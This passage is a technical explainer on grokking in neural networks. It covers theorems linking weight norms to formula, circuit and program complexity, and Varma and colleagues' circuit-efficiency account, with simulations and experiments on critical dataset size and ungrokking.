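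The experiments, which Mingard describes in more detail in the thesis, used functions of seven bits. The training sets had 16, 32, 64 or 96 of the 128 possible inputs, and the rest were the test set. Weights restricted to three values have no gradient, so the researchers trained the networks by random sampling. They proposed random changes to the weights and accepted them with a probability that depended on the training error and, when weight decay was on, on the norm.

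When the target was the parity of four of the seven bits, the network without weight decay found a fairly sparse solution with 89% test accuracy. With weight decay it reached 100%, and its first layer contained exactly the eight terms of the shortest formula. On parities of up to four bits, an exhaustive search for the shortest formula that fitted the training data did only slightly better than sampling with weight decay. A greedy method closer to ordinary training, which changed one weight at a time, gave similar learning curves.

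Weight decay did not help with larger parities. Without it, test accuracy on parities of six and seven bits never rose above chance, and on seven bits more training data made accuracy worse. A likely reason is that flipping any bit reverses the parity, so all the inputs closest to a held-out input have the opposite answer. The more of these inputs the network has trained on, the more likely a short formula that fits them is to get the held-out input wrong.

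Six XOR gates can compute the parity of seven bits. In a two-layer network, however, a low norm indicates a short formula, so functions with small circuits but long formulas still need a high norm. Penalizing circuit size itself requires more layers.

### Residual networks and small circuits

Jacot works with deep residual networks, in which every layer adds its output to a running list of numbers instead of replacing the list. The inputs and outputs are real numbers, but a Boolean circuit reads and writes numbers in binary, so it can only approximate the function. Jacot asks how many gates the circuit needs to stay within an error of ε.

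Jacot does not use the L2 norm. In deep fully connected networks, he notes, a small L2 norm mainly restricts a kind of rank. His measure multiplies the absolute value of each weight by the sensitivity of the output to that weight:

R(θ) = Σ |θᵢ| × ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖

This is the simpler of two versions in the paper. Rescaling a ReLU neuron as in Ongie and Parhi's example changes the plain norm but not R, because each product in the sum stays the same.

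R is useful because it limits how many connections the network needs. Jacot's argument for this resembles Bartlett's sampling argument:

1. Multiply each weight by a random number that averages 1 but is often 0. A parameter λᵢ controls how often weight i survives, and the expected number of surviving weights is at most Σ λᵢ.
2. For small changes, the expected squared error in the output is about Σ θᵢ² ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖² / λᵢ.
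3. For a fixed total of the λᵢ, the error is lowest when each λᵢ is proportional to that weight's term in R. The squared error is then R² divided by the total.
4. An error of ε therefore requires about R²/ε² connections.

If R is 10 and the permitted error is 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough, whether the network started with a million weights or a billion. Each remaining connection then becomes a small group of logic gates. Step 2 ignores the combined effect of removing many weights at once, so the actual proof uses a more cautious version of R. That version weights each connection by the largest activations that enter it and by how strongly later layers could amplify an error.

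For the other direction, Jacot turns a circuit into a network. With −1 for false and 1 for true, AND is a minimum, OR is a maximum and NOT is a change of sign. A few ReLUs can compute each one, for example min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Minimum and maximum never amplify an error, so the sensitivities stay low and R grows roughly in proportion to the number of gates.

Converting a circuit to a network and back is not guaranteed to recover the circuit's original size. Suppose a function has circuits of about ε^(−ω) gates for every error ε. The construction then gives residual networks in which R is about ε^(1−ω). Pruning such a network leaves R²/ε² connections, which is about ε^(−2ω), the square of the original number of gates. For ω = 3 and an error of 0.1, a circuit of 1,000 gates becomes a network with R around 100, and pruning that network guarantees only a circuit of about a million gates.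 Minimising R therefore leads to a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest one, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

A guarantee that allows the circuit size to be squared might not even exclude memorisation. The circuit for addition modulo 113 needs at most 69 gates, and 69² is 4,761. Shannon's counting argument shows that nearly every list of 3,830 arbitrary training answers needs more than 1,000 gates, but does not show that such a list needs as many as 4,761. The comparison is loose because Jacot's theorem concerns real-valued functions and has unspecified constants.

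Jacot suspects that the worst case occurs only when the circuit's intermediate results are very irregular. For functions composed of smooth steps, the known bounds are much closer to the best possible. The theorem also requires the function itself to be fairly smooth. A step function has a tiny circuit, but a network can approximate the jump only with very high sensitivities.

Jacot's most surprising claim is that the average of many functions that are "harder than Monte Carlo" needs at most a constant factor more gates than a single one of them, however many there are. A function is harder than Monte Carlo if the number of gates needed to approximate it to within ε grows as ε^(−γ), with γ above 2. The threshold is 2 because the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an average by random sampling, takes about 1/ε² samples to get within ε.

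The proof samples the functions at several levels of accuracy. It uses crude circuits for a large random sample, then adds corrections from increasingly accurate circuits for smaller and smaller samples. A few samples are enough at the most accurate levels because the corrections there are tiny. When γ is above 2, the few most accurate circuits account for most of the gates, so the number of functions hardly affects the gate count.

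The set of functions below a given complexity is then convex, up to a constant factor. In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global one, so a method that improves its answer step by step cannot get stuck at a poor one. Jacot hopes that this hidden convexity explains why gradient descent works at all. He estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, based on how slowly their error falls as the training data grows. This estimate assumes that circuit complexity is the limiting factor for these models.

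Gradient descent changes a network's weights, so training need not be convex even when the problem is convex over functions. Even a direct search in Jacot's convex setting would take more than polynomial time in the worst case, because the number of possible circuits grows exponentially with their size. Jacot presents the theorem as a first step and does not prove how gradient descent behaves.

R also treats duplicate paths differently from the L2 norm. For a path of k weights and strength c, R is k|c|, so two copies at half strength have the same total R as one at full strength. Plain weight decay in a deep network instead favours the single path. Jacot's theorem therefore covers a penalty that penalises redundancy less than the weight decay used in practice.

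### Looped transformers and short programs

A network that applies the same layer repeatedly can repeat its instructions, as a program can but a circuit cannot. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers of this kind, which can run any program because they add one position to their context at every pass. Each weight must be a whole-number multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum.

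Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for a function. Musat proves that as K grows,

smallest ‖θ‖² / δ² ~ K / log₂ K

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The same formula holds if the squares are replaced by absolute values or by any higher power, with the matching power of δ. This is because a nonzero weight is at least δ in size, and the cheapest networks consist almost entirely of weights of exactly that size. The left side is then nearly the number of nonzero weights.

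One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Without its unused neurons, a network with N nonzero weights fits into matrices with at most N rows and N columns. Describing each weight takes log₂ N bits for its column and, on average, a constant number of bits for its row and value. The program therefore consists of a description of about N log₂ N bits and a short piece of code that runs any network from its description.

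The other half stores a program in the positions of a network's nonzero weights, instead of in their values. There are 635,376 ways to place four nonzero weights in an 8-by-8 grid, so the choice of positions encodes about 19 bits, or almost five per weight. In larger and emptier grids, each weight encodes more. Musat adds a small circuit that reads the grid one cell at a time, using one counter for the row and one for the column, and copies the program into the context. Another part of the network, of fixed size, then executes it.

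For a shortest program of one million bits, log₂ K is 19.9 and the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights. Musat's construction needs far more at this size. Its grid has 2,518 rows and 2,518 columns and, by the proof's estimate, about 375,000 nonzero weights. Counting the possible arrangements exactly lowers this to about 146,000, and the reading circuit adds at most 28,000 more. By the proof's estimate, the grid comes within 10% of the formula only when the program's length in bits is a number with about 114 digits.

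The formula is also of little use for very short programs. For the 160-bit Python rule for addition modulo 113, it gives 22 weights, which is surely too few to run a general-purpose language. The theorem describes how the minimum norm grows as programs get longer, and for short ones a fixed overhead could outweigh the difference in norm between a short rule and a memorised table.

Musat uses the first half of the proof to derive a bound on test error, of the kind the previous section gave for short descriptions. For a network that fits n training examples, the main term is N log₂ N / n, where N is now ‖θ‖²/δ². The bound also contains an unspecified constant multiple of N. It is informative only if N is well below n.

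The theorem does not cover the addition networks of Nanda and colleagues, which have one layer and no loop. Musat expects it to hold for most looped designs that can run any program, as long as their weights have constant precision.

### From the theorems to ordinary training

| Theorem | Network | Quantity to minimise | Corresponding complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mingard and colleagues | Two layers, weights −1, 0 or 1 | Number of nonzero weights | Shortest formula, exactly |
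| Jacot | Residual, real-valued weights | Weights times sensitivities | Smallest circuit, up to a square |
| Musat | Looped, weights in fixed steps | Nearly the number of nonzero weights | Shortest program, in the limit |

None of these quantities is the L2 norm of an ordinary deep network. The theorems of Mingard and colleagues and of Musat depend heavily on the restriction on the weights. If the smallest possible nonzero weight is 1, a network cannot replace one weight of 1 with a hundred weights of 0.01, so reducing the norm means removing connections. The 32-bit numbers common in training have steps much smaller than a typical weight, so a network that uses them can make that replacement. Only the multiplication of weights across layers then discourages it.

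Some limit on precision is still necessary. With unlimited precision, a single small weight could hold an entire program in its digits, and we could infer nothing about the program's length from the norm.

The theorems also describe the lowest value a quantity can take, but training may stop at a higher one. When all the weights in a path of three or more are close to zero, their product is much smaller than their squares, so the penalty outweighs anything the path could contribute to the answer. Zero is therefore a local minimum for that path. Weight decay, which removes superfluous paths, will also hold this one at zero, even if it belongs to a circuit with a lower penalty than the one in use.

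Kolb and colleagues proved that the factorised network has the same minima as a network with a sparsity penalty, but in practice they found that gradient descent reached sparse solutions only with large enough steps. In one experiment with four factors per weight, large steps produced a network with 99.4% of its weights at zero. Steps that were too small produced no such sparsity, yet the network generalised equally well, so a small circuit was not necessary for good test accuracy in this experiment.

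For looped transformers, no algorithm can compute the smallest norm for every output. If one could, Musat's formula would turn that norm into a good estimate of the length of the shortest program, which no algorithm can provide in general. Musat also shows that the global minimum of the training loss plus a weight penalty compresses the data almost as well as the best possible program. But the strength of the penalty must be set according to the complexity of the task, which nobody knows in advance.

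Parity illustrates the same gap for residual networks. The parity of any subset of 40 bits has a circuit of at most 117 AND and OR gates, and Jacot's construction turns that circuit into a network with a low R. But if the subset is large and unknown, the gradient contains almost no information about it. Jacot expects networks to learn a composition of simple circuits one piece at a time, and notes that this seems to require each intermediate result to be correlated with the final answer. In a parity calculation, the intermediate results are not correlated with it.

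Training may not need to reach the minimum if most networks with suitable weights compute simple functions anyway. Mingard found evidence of this for Boolean functions in experiments with random weights in networks without loops. Musat looked for a similar effect in looped transformers by drawing all the weights independently from the same distribution and letting the network grow. The chance of a small norm falls to zero if the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, and almost no network ever produces any output if that number stays finite. Musat calls these findings preliminary, and it remains open whether the networks with many nonzero weights still favour short programs for some other reason.

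## Why weight decay can favour the circuit that generalises

The theorems above compare the smallest weights with which a network can compute different functions. A narrower question is why weight decay would move a network that has just memorised its training pairs, and so already answers them all correctly, to another circuit instead of just shrinking the one it has. Varma and colleagues' explanation requires only that the generalising circuit produce equally large logits from smaller weights than the memorising circuit. They don't measure the complexity of either circuit.

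### Three premises

Their argument starts from these premises:

- *Two ways to fit the data.* A memorising circuit and a generalising circuit both do well on the training set, but only the generalising one does well on the test set.
- *Efficiency.* The generalising circuit reaches the same training loss with a lower parameter norm.
- *Speed.* The network learns the memorising circuit first, because the generalising one develops more slowly.

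Early in training, only the memorising circuit is strong, so training accuracy reaches 100% while test accuracy stays low. The memorising circuit's logits grow until weight decay balances the cross-entropy, and the network would stay at that balance if it had no other circuit.

As the generalising circuit develops, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one, even if its logits on the training pairs stay the same. Raising the correct logit by 0.1 on a training pair lowers the cross-entropy by the same amount whichever circuit supplies the increase, but the generalising circuit can supply it with less weight. The two circuits give different answers on held-back pairs, and test accuracy rises when the generalising circuit's logits become larger than the memorising circuit's.

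Nanda and colleagues had already supplied evidence on two of these points for addition modulo 113. They found the rotation circuit and used progress measures to show it growing long after training accuracy was perfect. Testing the efficiency premise required new experiments, described in the next section, that compared networks trained on different amounts of data.

### Earlier versions of the argument

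In *Hypothesis*, Pope (2022) argued that gradient descent favours general circuits because more training examples reinforce them. Only one example strengthens a circuit that stores a single answer, and updates from the other examples tend to damage it. Pope expected shallow circuits to merge step by step into more general ones.

Rohin Shah, later one of Varma's co-authors, disagreed in the comments. Shah pointed out that memorisation takes many parameters, each supported by a single example, so it might give the right answer a probability of only 0.95 instead of 0.99. A general circuit could then raise that probability, an idea close to the efficiency premise. Shah also expected the network to switch quickly once it had found the general circuit, and suggested that a much higher learning rate should then make the switch even faster. Shah gave up that last prediction after Tom Lieberum tested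 it. The higher rate worked on an easy task but never on combining permutations, and on modular division a fivefold increase destroyed the progress already made.

Nanda and colleagues proposed in an appendix that weight decay favours the rule because, at the same training loss, it needs smaller weights than a memorised list. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, put forward a more general theory with the same three ingredients. They model a network as a set of "patterns". At step t, pattern i classifies a training example correctly with probability

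pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

which is an S-shaped curve with final height γᵢ, steepness αᵢ and midpoint bᵢ. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. Each pattern also has a generalisation score between 0 and 1. When several patterns are right about the same example, the model averages their scores, unless one of them is "preferred", in which case only its score counts.

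Suppose a memorising pattern with score 0 and a general pattern with score 1 both fit every training example. Test accuracy then ends at 50% if neither pattern is preferred, and at 100% if the general one is preferred. So the model reproduces complete grokking only if someone adds this preference as an assumption. Davies and colleagues attribute the preference to the network's inductive biases, and speculate that weight decay speeds up generalisation by hindering memorisation. Varma and colleagues' main addition was to replace this unexplained preference with a measurable quantity.

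Davies and colleagues tried to connect grokking with double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network gets bigger or trains for longer. In their model, changing the final heights of the learning curves for a fast heuristic and a slow general pattern turns one effect into the other. They also trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97. For a fixed number of training steps, test loss rose around the width at which the network could only just fit the training set, then fell again in wider networks. Delayed generalisation can therefore occur as networks get bigger, as well as when they train for longer.

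Their division runs also show how badly memorisation can do on the test set. The networks first learned that 0 divided by anything is 0, which put test accuracy slightly above chance, but they then did worse than chance on the remaining test pairs. Davies and colleagues think this is because, for any other dividend, each answer belongs to exactly one divisor. An answer memorised for one pair is therefore wrong for every other pair with the same dividend.

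### Comparing circuits at equal logits

To define efficiency, Varma and colleagues first scale all the circuits so that their average logits are the same size. P is the parameter norm of a circuit at this common scale, and the circuit with the lower P is the more efficient. A circuit can then be used at any strength w, which multiplies its logits by w. Because the logits of a κ-layer ReLU network without biases grow as the κth power of its weights, strength w requires a norm of

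P′ = w^(1/κ) × P

P measures a circuit's efficiency better than the size of the logits divided by the norm, because P does not depend on how strongly the network uses the circuit. The ratio changes with w, so it can rank circuits wrongly. For example, a three-layer network might have two circuits, one with P = 1 and one with P = 2. At strength 8, the first has a norm of 2 and a ratio of 4. At strength 64, the second has a norm of 8 and a ratio of 8. The second looks twice as efficient, yet the first could reach strength 64 with a norm of only 4. The rate at which logits grow with norm also changes with w, so it can rank circuits wrongly too.

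This works because the paper gives every circuit the same κ. If the circuits scaled differently, their ranking would depend on the strength at which they were compared. For example, a circuit with P = 1 and κ = 1 has a smaller norm at strength 1 than a circuit with P = 1.5 and κ = 3 (1 versus 1.5), but a larger norm at strength 8 (8 versus 3). Two circuits in a transformer might well scale differently, because signals can skip layers and so pass through different numbers of weights.

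### A simulation with two lookup tables

Varma and colleagues checked that the three premises are enough to produce grokking by building a model that contains little else. It consists of two fixed lookup tables with 113 possible answers. For a training input, both tables give the right answer a logit of 1 and every other answer 0. For a test input, the generalising table does the same, but the memorising table gives its 1 to a wrong answer. Training cannot change the tables, only their strengths, w_G and w_M. The training loss is

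log(1 + 112 e^(−(w_G + w_M)))

plus a penalty proportional to

w_G^(2/κ) P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) P_M²

with κ set to 1.2.

The simulation controls the speed of learning by making each strength the product of two numbers, an idea borrowed from Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other one, so a small starting value makes both change slowly. The first number starts at 0 for both tables. The second starts at 1 for the memorising table and, in the standard run, at 0.005 for the generalising one. After one step, the memorising table is 40,000 times as strong as the generalising one.

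| Run | P_G | P_M | Starting value for the generalising table | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three premises | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | Test loss stays high, then falls late |
| Generalising table less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | Test loss never falls |
| Equal speed | 1 | 2 | 1 | Test loss falls along with training loss |

In the first run, the generalising table was growing noticeably by about step 2,500 and then took over from the memorising one. With the memorising table alone, the calculated strength would settle at about 7. With both tables available, the calculated total strength at the minimum is between 8 and 9, but the squared norm is about two-thirds lower. So the network becomes more confident on its training data while its weights shrink.

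The simulation shows that the premises are sufficient, but not that a real network satisfies them, since they were all built into the simulation. Test accuracy in the simulation also jumps from 0% to 100% when w_G passes w_M, because all test inputs behave alike. In trained networks, it passes through the values in between. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2024), Varma attributed this difference to real generalising circuits being more confident on some inputs than on others, so they overtake the memorising circuit at different times for different inputs.

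### When the cheaper circuit takes everything

Should the network drop the less efficient circuit altogether, or just use it less? Varma and colleagues prove that this depends on κ. Suppose several circuits give identical logits on the training data, and the total loss is the training loss plus the L2 penalty above. At the strengths that minimise the total loss:

- If κ ≥ 2, every circuit whose P is above the lowest has strength zero.
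- If 0 < κ < 2, the strengths are proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), so every circuit keeps some strength unless they are all at zero.

The proof moves strength between circuits. Since their training logits are identical, the cross-entropy depends only on the total strength, so the remaining problem is to divide that total with the smallest penalty. A circuit's penalty is proportional to P² w^(2/κ). When κ is above 2, each extra unit of strength adds less penalty than the one before, so the penalty is smallest when all the strength is added to the strongest circuit. When κ is below 2, each extra unit adds more penalty than the one before, and the first bit of strength in any circuit adds almost none. The penalty is then smallest when a little more strength would add the same penalty in every circuit.

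In the simulation, κ is 1.2, so the exponent 2κ/(2−κ) is 3. The memorising table has twice the norm of the generalising one, so the generalising table ends up 2³ = 8 times as strong. The table below gives the squared norm for several ways of dividing a total strength of 9 between them.

| Strength (generalising, memorising) | κ = 1.2 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9, 0 | 38.9 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
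| 8, 1 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 4.5, 4.5 | 61.3 | 22.5 | 13.6 |
| 0, 9 | 155.8 | 36.0 | 17.3 |

The result is very sensitive to κ. With the same two norms, the generalising circuit is 4 times as strong at κ = 1, 64 times at 1.5 and about 262,000 times at 1.8. In the interview, Varma predicted from this that if κ is low enough, a network should keep a little memorisation even when its training set is large, and so do slightly better on training data than on test data. Varma said that networks do show this gap. This is weak support, because many other theories also predict it.

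A κ of 1.2 is hard to reconcile with the layered networks that inspired the formula. A ReLU network with a single hidden layer has κ = 2, and deeper ones have a higher κ. According to the theorem, such networks should keep only the most efficient circuit. But trained networks sometimes end up with a mixture of circuits (see the next section), which fits a κ below 2 better.

When κ is above 2, gradient descent may not reach this minimum, for the same reason that weight decay can hold a path of three or more weights at zero. Suppose κ is 3, the norms are again 1 and 2, and the memorising circuit is at its balance. The generalising circuit can then grow only once it has reached 1/64 of the memorising circuit's strength. With κ = 1.2 there is no such threshold, and the generalising table in the simulation can grow from almost nothing. So when κ is above 2, where only the efficient circuit would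 remain at the minimum, something other than this competition has to start its growth.

### Circuits that share weights

The formula for the penalty adds up the squared norms of the circuits, as if each had its own weights. The circuits interact only when their logits are added. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan objected that a network's output isn't linear in its weights, so a weighted sum of two sets of weights doesn't simply produce a weighted sum of their outputs. Varma agreed that independent circuits are "completely unrealistic" but defended the model because it predicts well.

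Varma also said that the two circuits definitely share some parameters. When a network memorises and later generalises, much of its norm comes from the same weights before and after, far more than chance would produce. Varma suspects that both circuits use whichever weights happened to start out large. In that case, the model overstates what the network gains by removing the memorising circuit, because some of the large weights have to stay for the generalising one.

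Other experiments give partial support for treating the circuits as separate. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), networks learned modular addition from data in which 35% of the training labels were wrong. Removing a significant share of the neurons, starting with the least periodic, did not increase the test error. Liu and Lu found that in wide enough networks, the neurons that generalised best did not overlap with a small set that could still reproduce the wrong labels. But even after frequency filtering, the selected neurons generalised far less well than the whole filtered network, so much of the rule was in the neurons left out. Finding separate groups of neurons that each do part of the job therefore does not establish that the network has two separate circuits.

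A network can also change a circuit in ways the model leaves out. Varma pointed out that duplicating a circuit is more efficient than scaling it up, if the network has room. Under the paper's formula, this holds only when κ is below 2, as with the parallel paths in the previous section.

Where duplication does help, the number of copies matters as well as the efficiency of each. In the simulation, the generalising table is eight times as strong as the memorising table, so eight memorising tables with the same norm would together match it. The amount of unused room in a network could therefore affect which algorithm dominates, even if the most efficient circuit of each kind stayed the same.

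The exchange argument also depends on the two circuits giving identical training logits. If a generalising circuit gives weak logits on certain training pairs, as a pizza circuit does for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, most of the remaining cross-entropy comes from those pairs. A circuit that memorises only those pairs could then reduce the cross-entropy by more than it adds to the weight penalty, even when κ is above 2. The exchange argument doesn't rule this out, because strengthening one circuit no longer makes up for weakening the other on every pair.

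### Circuits in between

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation requires two clusters of circuits, one efficient but slow to learn and the other inefficient but quick to learn, with nothing in between. If there were intermediate circuits, a network could improve in small steps, and test accuracy might not jump suddenly.

This was also the main dispute between Pope and Shah in 2022. Pope thought that many shallow circuits gradually combined. Shah agreed that most networks probably learn this way, which would explain why their loss usually falls smoothly, but thought that an abstract arithmetic task might have "only two solutions", the list and the true rule. On Shah's view, grokking is rare because few tasks have such a gap between solutions.

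As evidence for gradual merging, Pope pointed to a replication in which the loss on held-out examples started to fall around step 13,000, while the lowest values of the training loss did not fall until about step 23,000. This timing does not settle which of the two views is right. If weight decay was on, a network that replaced one circuit with another while its training logits stayed constant would show the same pattern.

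Even modular addition has at least one solution between the list and the rule, a shorter list that stores one answer for both a+b and b+a. In one of Lieberum's runs, test accuracy had reached nearly 50% by the time training accuracy was perfect, and Shah noted that a network would score about this much if it had learned only that order doesn't matter. The shorter list still has to grow with the data, so the gap between it and the rule remains, but "memorising" therefore covers circuits with different norms and test accuracies.

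Varma and colleagues found that the efficiency of both memorising and generalising circuits varies widely between networks trained from different random starting weights. They suggest that different choices of frequencies could explain this for the rotation rule. In the interview, Varma said that the number of frequencies and their relative strengths could also matter, and took the differences as a sign that gradient descent does not always find the most efficient circuit. The post *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons* goes further and describes memorisation and generalisation as a spectrum of circuits with different efficiencies.

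For a wide spectrum of circuits, the theorem still gives the mixture with the lowest loss. With κ = 1.2 and norms of 1, 1.5 and 2, for example, the circuits' strengths are in the ratio 1 to 0.30 to 0.125. But the theorem can no longer explain a single late jump by itself. Varma and colleagues expect networks trained on realistic tasks to have many families of circuits, each contributing something different, such as spelling, grammar or arithmetic. They note that efficiency is not well defined in that setting, because no single circuit fits all the training data.

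### Efficiency is narrower than complexity

Efficiency in this sense depends only on the size of the weights, which need not reflect the number of gates or connections. In one special case, the norm is related to description length. Varma mentioned a 1993 paper, probably by Geoffrey Hinton, that derives the L2 penalty from the number of bits needed to send a network's weights as a message. If sender and receiver assume that the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero with spread σ, then at a fixed precision a weight w takes w²/(2σ² ln 2) more bits than a weight of zero. The sum of the squared weights is then proportional to the total number of extra bits. But the code also uses bits for every zero weight, so it does not reward a small circuit as such.

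Varma and colleagues note that limited room in the activations and interference between circuits may also affect which circuits gradient descent selects. In the interview, Varma suggested that circuits might also differ in how many parameters they need, how well they survive dropout, and how likely they are to appear in a randomly initialised network. Each could serve as a measure of efficiency, and the same argument would apply as long as memorisation became less efficient with more data and the rule did not. The theorem would need a new derivation, because the threshold at κ = 2 comes from the square in the L2 penalty. For a penalty on the qth power of the weights, the paper proves the same result with the threshold at q.

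More recent work supports the role of weight decay but doesn't confirm every premise. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared training methods on modular addition. Networks trained by ordinary backpropagation grokked. Those trained by feedback alignment, which passes errors backwards through fixed random weights, fitted the training set, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. The same happened with sign-SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient.

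According to the paper, once a network fits its data, weight decay removes weight along directions that leave the training outputs unchanged, but an update that isn't a true gradient can keep weight there. The amount of weight left in these directions separated the networks that grokked from those that did not, with no overlap across nine configurations, each run from three random starts. In Varma and colleagues' model, shifting strength from the memorising circuit to the generalising one is a move in one of these directions. However, the measurement does not show that the removed weight belonged to a memorising circuit or that the remaining circuit was more efficient.

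*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises the question of whether a smaller norm helps the network find a general solution, or whether finding that solution allows the norm to fall without harming accuracy. In the simulation, the generalising table starts to grow before the total norm falls, but it can replace the memorising table only because weight decay favours the replacement. The theory therefore predicts a falling norm during grokking, but a falling norm fits the other explanation equally well.

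The most direct objection is that some networks grok without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports such cases on modular arithmetic, in which the norm rose throughout training. The rising norm alone does not show that the generalising circuit is inefficient, because efficiency compares norms at equal logits, and the logits may have risen too. But weight decay cannot have selected the circuit in those runs. Varma and colleagues had already conceded that their explanation is incomplete for this reason. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar effect, which adds to that of weight decay, and claim only that efficiency is part of the explanation when weight decay is present.

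## How the amount of training data decides which circuit wins

With weight decay, the efficiency explanation holds only if the generalising circuit has a smaller norm than the memorising one, which cannot be true for every training set. A network could memorise five sums with very little weight, but the rotation rule needs its waves and products even for five sums. Varma and colleagues therefore expected networks to memorise small training sets and learn the rule from large ones.

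### Where the two costs cross

On average, adding a training example cannot lower the norm a network needs to reach the same logits, assuming that training finds the best solution for each training set. If a network trained on D examples plus one more reached the same logits with a smaller norm than a network trained on only the D examples, it would also be the better solution for those D examples. Training on them should therefore have produced it already.

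The extra example almost always raises the norm of a network that uses a list, because the network gets the example wrong and needs more weight to correct its answer. A network that uses the rule already gives the right answer, so it can stay as it is.

Let P_G be the norm of the generalising circuit and P_M(D) the norm of a circuit that memorises D examples, both at the same logit scale. P_G is constant and P_M rises with D, so they cross at most once. Varma and colleagues call the crossing point the critical dataset size:

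P_M(D_crit) = P_G

Suppose, for illustration, that the squared norm of the memorising circuit is proportional to D. For κ below 2, the theorem in the previous section then gives the ratio of the two circuits' strengths as

w_G / w_M = (D / D_crit)^(κ/(2−κ))

| D / D_crit | Ratio for κ = 1.2 | Ratio for κ = 1.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 512 |
| 4 | 8 | 262,144 |

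The formula does not include α, the strength of weight decay. Stronger weight decay weakens both circuits but does not change which one is more efficient, so D_crit should be the same for any α above zero.

If D_crit is larger than the whole table of possible inputs, weight decay never favours the rule. This might be why Power and colleagues' networks failed to generalise on x³ + xy² + y even with 95% of the table, though the networks may just have needed more training.

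Varma and colleagues tested four predictions:

- At fixed logits, the norm of memorising networks rises with the number of examples, while the norm of generalising networks stays the same.
- A network that has generalised returns to memorising if it continues training on far fewer than D_crit examples. They call this *ungrokking*, and expected final test accuracy to change sharply around D_crit.
- The final test accuracy after ungrokking does not depend on the strength of weight decay.
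- Near D_crit, a network may reach middling test accuracy long after it has memorised its examples, which they call *semi-grokking*. The theory allows this but does not require it, because one circuit takes all the strength if κ is 2 or more.

### Measuring the two costs

Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, using the same dimensions as Nanda and colleagues. To measure each circuit's efficiency separately, they needed networks that contained only one circuit. For the memorising circuit, they trained networks on random labels, which no rule can predict. For the circuit that computes the rule, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those in which the rotation waves accounted for more than 95% of the norm of the logits.

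They varied the random seed, the weight decay and the number of training examples, and recorded the correct logit and the parameter norm of each network. They then sorted the networks into six groups with similar logits and plotted norm against dataset size within each group. The curves rose for the memorising networks and were flat for the generalising ones, as predicted.

Efficiency varied more between seeds for memorising networks than for generalising ones, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some of the generalising ones. Even among the generalising networks, the variation was large enough that Varma and colleagues saw higher logits with a higher norm only when they compared runs with the same seed and dataset size. If efficiency varies this much, each seed has its own critical dataset size.

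Random labels also make memorisation slightly harder than in the real task, where mirror-image pairs can share an answer. The difference is small near the threshold. When the training set contains 12% of the table, only about 12% of its pairs have their mirror image there too, so sharing answers would shorten the list to memorise by about 6%.

Other experiments have measured how long networks take to memorise data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* found that the time needed to fit random labels grows exponentially with the share of the network's capacity that the labels take up. According to its fitted curve, the time triples when that share rises from 10% to 20%.

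Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, added four random bits to each answer in a sequence-alignment task. Networks took longer to memorise these bits as the dataset grew, and on large datasets they learned the much longer rule-based part of the answer first. However, *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) found that the number of steps needed to memorise modular addition hardly changed with the number of examples. These results concern training time, not norm, so none of them replicates the norm measurements.

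### Retraining on fewer examples

To test for ungrokking, Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued training on a small subset. They used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494, each about 25% larger than the one before, with ten seeds per size.

On small enough subsets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Final test accuracy changed sharply with subset size, though some networks trained on mid-sized subsets ended with intermediate accuracy. When Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with different strengths of weight decay, accuracy varied with subset size in almost the same way.

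The rule still gave the right answer to every example in the subset. Ungrokking therefore differs from most cases of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning from new examples. Here the only change to the data was that some examples were removed.

Varma and colleagues also retrained networks on other modular arithmetic tasks and on combining permutations, for 100,000 steps each. Test accuracy often fell to nearly zero on these tasks too, and for most of them the transition point did not depend on weight decay.

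The retrained addition networks also contained more of the rule when they were trained on more data. The ratio of the rotation part of the correct logit to the remainder rose by six orders of magnitude over the range of subset sizes. Over that range, the illustrative formula above gives a rise of 7.5-fold with κ = 1.2 and about 180,000-fold with κ = 1.8. This is only weak evidence that κ is close to 2, because the remainder is a poor measure of memorisation and the ratio becomes extreme when either part is near zero.

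### Partial generalisation

Semi-grokking was harder to demonstrate. The time a network needs to generalise rises steeply as the training set shrinks, and differences between seeds make it hard to pick a size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks on slightly more data than their estimate of D_crit, using ten seeds at each of 20 sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples. They hoped that some of these networks would have an unusually inefficient generalising circuit or an unusually efficient memorising circuit, which would make the two about equally efficient.

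At least six runs clearly ended with partial generalisation, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels, before they generalised completely. One run with 1,532 training examples reached about 55% test accuracy around epoch 8 million and stayed there for 10 million epochs. Its parameter norm then dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent had found a more efficient version of the rule. They could not explain why the test loss rose again around epoch 32 million.

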